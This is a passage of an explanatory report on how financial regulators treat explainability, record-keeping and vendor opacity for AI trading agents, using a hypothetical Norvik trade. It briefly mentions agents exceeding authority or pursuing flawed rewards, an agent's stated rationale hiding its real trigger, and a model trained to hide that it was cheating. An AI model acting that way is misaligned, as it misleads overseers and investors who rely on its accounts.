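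American brokers also answer to FINRA, an industry body that the SEC supervises. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA warns that AI agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain", and that agents may exceed their authority or pursue badly designed rewards. It suggests that firms using generative AI store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also suggests that firms using agents consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions.

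A firm that did all this would have much of what an auditor needs to reconstruct the Norvik trade. But FINRA presents these points as things firms may want to consider. Firms are bound by existing law, including the duty to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, which FINRA says applies to AI as to any other technology. FINRA returned to agents a year later, and it wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI in 2027, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

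Banks have had separate guidance on models since 2011, originally in SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

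SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance clearly covers the regression that forecast a 1.3% gain for Norvik and clearly excludes the language-model agent. A reinforcement-learning agent could fall on either side, because SR 26-2 doesn't define "agentic". Banks therefore have almost no guidance for the models they find hardest to explain, though they have detailed guidance for the ones they can read most easily.

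The Federal Reserve tells banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The agencies intend to gather views first, through a request for information on generative and agentic AI. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reported this plan in April, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July.

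### Britain, Canada and India

Britain kept a version of RTS 6 in its law after leaving the EU, according to *MiFID RTS 6* in the handbook of the FCA, the country's markets regulator. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, added guidance on models in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that SS1/23 treats a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity. Complex models call for closer checks, so a bank with an opaque model has more validation to do but doesn't have to explain each output.

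Canada's guideline E-23 comes from OSFI, which supervises the country's banks and insurers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the 2023 draft, under which the people who validate a model should make sure that those who need to understand it can. The final version, which OSFI published in September 2025, covers models that use AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

India has gone furthest in regulating trading algorithms according to whether users can know their logic. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules on algorithms that brokers offer to private investors. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026. They class an algorithm as a "white box" if the provider discloses its logic so that users can reproduce it, and as a "black box" if users don't know the logic and can't reproduce it. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a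 detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again with a new report. Exchanges also give each algorithm an identifier, which its orders must carry.

Whether an algorithm counts as a black box depends on what the user knows. A secret two-line formula is a black box, even though its author can explain every trade. So is a neural network that nobody understands, and its research report may only describe in general terms what the provider thinks it does. The duty to register again when the logic changes suits software that people rewrite from time to time, but it is hard to apply to an agent that learns every day, because either each day's learning counts as a change of logic or none of it does.

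### Rules about systems and questions about trades

Nearly all these duties concern a system over its lifetime, but some suitability rules are closer to governing individual trades. An EU firm that manages a private client's portfolio must make sure its trades suit the client's finances, objectives and tolerance for loss, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. An American broker that recommends a share to a private customer needs a reasonable basis for believing that buying it is in the customer's best interest.

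These duties require a firm to justify a trade, which it can do without explaining why the agent made it. For example, the firm could show that a position in Norvik suited a wealthy client who wanted risky shares, yet never discover that a story from 2024 had prompted the purchase.

None of the texts described here sets a standard for recording an AI agent's decision or provides a test of whether the agent's own account is true. They also do not tell firms to test a rationale by rerunning the agent, or to keep what they would need to do so. A firm could therefore respond to ESMA's call for explanations with a poor one. If asked to explain the Norvik trade, for example, it could hand over the stored rationale, which mentions only momentum, and the supervisor would have no published standard for rejecting it.

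### When the vendor keeps the details

Most firms can't afford to build a large language model, so they rent one. A firm that buys software is still fully responsible under the European regulation RTS 6, and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. ESMA expects firms to understand and control the design, testing and operation of the algorithms they use.

A fund that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic has no control over the model's design and knows little about its training. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators differ on what a firm should do about this.

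| Authority | What a firm should do about a model it can't see into |
|---|---|
| ESMA | Secure enough access by contract, and keep the power to stop the algorithm without the vendor's consent |
| US banking agencies, 2011 | Rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how outputs respond to inputs |
| US banking agencies, 2026 | Develop an understanding of the model's design, data and performance, and monitor its results |
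| Japan's Financial Services Agency | Validate it on the best information available |
| Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates | Treat a model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for its purpose |

Taken literally, the Emirati standard would rule out every trading agent built on a rented language model and most agents built on open-weight models. The Japanese standard permits nearly any agent, as long as the firm has tried to explain the agent's decisions. ESMA's approach works well for stopping an agent, since the firm can cut its connection to the broker, but less well for explaining the agent's decisions, because a small fund has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

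Firms can control some of the problem. FINRA advises brokers to list the version of each vendor product they use and to review its default settings. That would help prevent logging errors like the ones Khatchadourian found. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention an EU code of practice with a standard form for documenting general-purpose models. The form can describe how a vendor trained a model, but a fund won't learn from it that the vendor changed the model the night before the fund bought Norvik.

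### Trade secrets

Trading firms have reason to withhold details because a strategy makes money only until competitors copy it. Accurate explanations of individual trades can reveal it. Suppose a rival knows that the Norvik agent adds up a momentum score and a news score with fixed weights. The firm tells one investor that Norvik's scores were 2 and 1 and its forecast was 1.3%, and that Selby's scores were 2 and 0 and its forecast was 1.0%. The rival can work out the whole formula from these two explanations, since Selby's figures show that each point of momentum adds 0.5%, and Norvik's then show that each point of news adds 0.3%.

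Disclosing how a trading system works can reveal a firm's strategy, although a neural network would reveal it less quickly than a simpler program. Firms' objections to disclosure have already defeated one attempt at regulation. In 2015 the American futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed that automated traders keep their source code ready for official inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable property and that the government might not keep it safe. The CFTC softened the plan the next year and withdrew it in 2020.

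Secrecy gives firms a stronger reason to withhold information from investors and the public than from a supervisor, who can keep it confidential. In the phone contract case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. A financial supervisor could similarly examine the Norvik formula and tell the investor only whether the purchase was based on correct data. The investor would have to trust the supervisor, but would learn what matters most for deciding whether to stay.

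### Less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' institute for financial supervisors, argue that strict explainability requirements can do harm. Under current guidelines, riskier models need more thorough checks, and a lack of explainability is a reason to rate a model as risky. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strictest demands for explanation. If supervisors enforced these demands fully, banks and insurers might have to give up models that manage risk better.

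They first suggest that developers who choose a complex model over a simpler one should have to justify the choice by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios. Their bolder proposal is to allow some models that miss the explainability standard if they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was.

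In return, the firm would accept safeguards. These might include frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, along with closer monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions, and for the most sensitive uses the firm would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appeared. The proposal is stricter for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors might allow opaque models only for some kinds of risk, or set a higher minimum for the capital requirement they calculate.

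The condition about performance is reasonable for a lender, which can compare two models on many thousands of loans. It is much harder to meet in trading. Suppose an opaque model earns 12% a year above the risk-free rate and a readable one earns 10%, both with a volatility of 10%, and that their returns have a correlation of 0.8. The volatility of the difference between them is

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) ≈ 6.3%

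For the average difference of 2% to reach two standard errors, the firm would need

(2 × 6.3 / 2)² ≈ 40 years

of results. A fund could rely on backtests instead, but those are exactly the results that leaked information and chance patterns distort. Enforced strictly, the condition would exclude most opaque trading agents. Enforced loosely, it would let firms buy an exemption with a good backtest.

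The safeguards suit trading better than the condition does. Circuit breakers and position limits cap losses regardless of why the agent traded. Repeatability tests are less useful than they sound, because an agent can make the same bad decision every time. Data controls would have helped most in the Norvik case, where a routine check of the story's date would have prevented the purchase without anyone having to explain the neural network.

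### Stricter duties or existing rules

Some people want regulators to demand more. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see how AI develops, and called for guidance on what senior managers must know about the AI they are responsible for. Besides their own proposal, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a stricter option that would require firms to use inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least to apply several explanation methods to opaque ones.

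The strongest argument for stricter duties is that a supervisor's power to ask questions is of little use if the information needed to answer them no longer exists. For a language-model agent, that information can disappear within months, when the vendor retires the model or the firm deletes the prompts. A firm that expects awkward questions also has a reason to keep fewer records. Private investors would gain the most from stricter duties, because they have few other ways to judge an agent.

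The argument is weaker for rules about the content of explanations. A duty to attach a SHAP chart to every trade would produce many charts whose accuracy nobody could check. Penalties for firms whose agents give bad reasons might lead developers to train agents to give better-sounding ones, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning that it was cheating.

Others think the existing rules are enough. This is largely FINRA's position, and in 2025 Britain's markets regulator also said it did not plan extra rules for AI. Rules that don't name a technology last longer. A detailed rule about prompts might be out of date within two years. The European Commission adopted RTS 6 in 2016, before anyone had built a language-model trading agent, and its requirements for limits, testing and named responsibility apply to such agents without amendment. American regulators also penalised Knight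 Capital and Two Sigma under general duties.

But those cases were about careless people and weak controls, which general duties cover well. Those duties are less useful when the dispute is about what an agent relied on. MiFID II requires firms to keep records "sufficient" for a supervisor to monitor compliance, and a supervisor might argue that the records for an AI agent must include its inputs and model version. Until one does, each firm can decide what is sufficient.

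Regulators could close this gap without settling which explanation methods work. The EU's record for high-frequency orders already has a field for the algorithm that made the decision. A similar record for AI agents could add the five elements that Ren and colleagues looked for in published studies, from the inputs to any human approval. The agent's stated reasoning might still be false, but a supervisor who doubted it would find the old story, with its wrong date, in the record. If the model still existed, the supervisor could also have the firm rerun the agent without that story.
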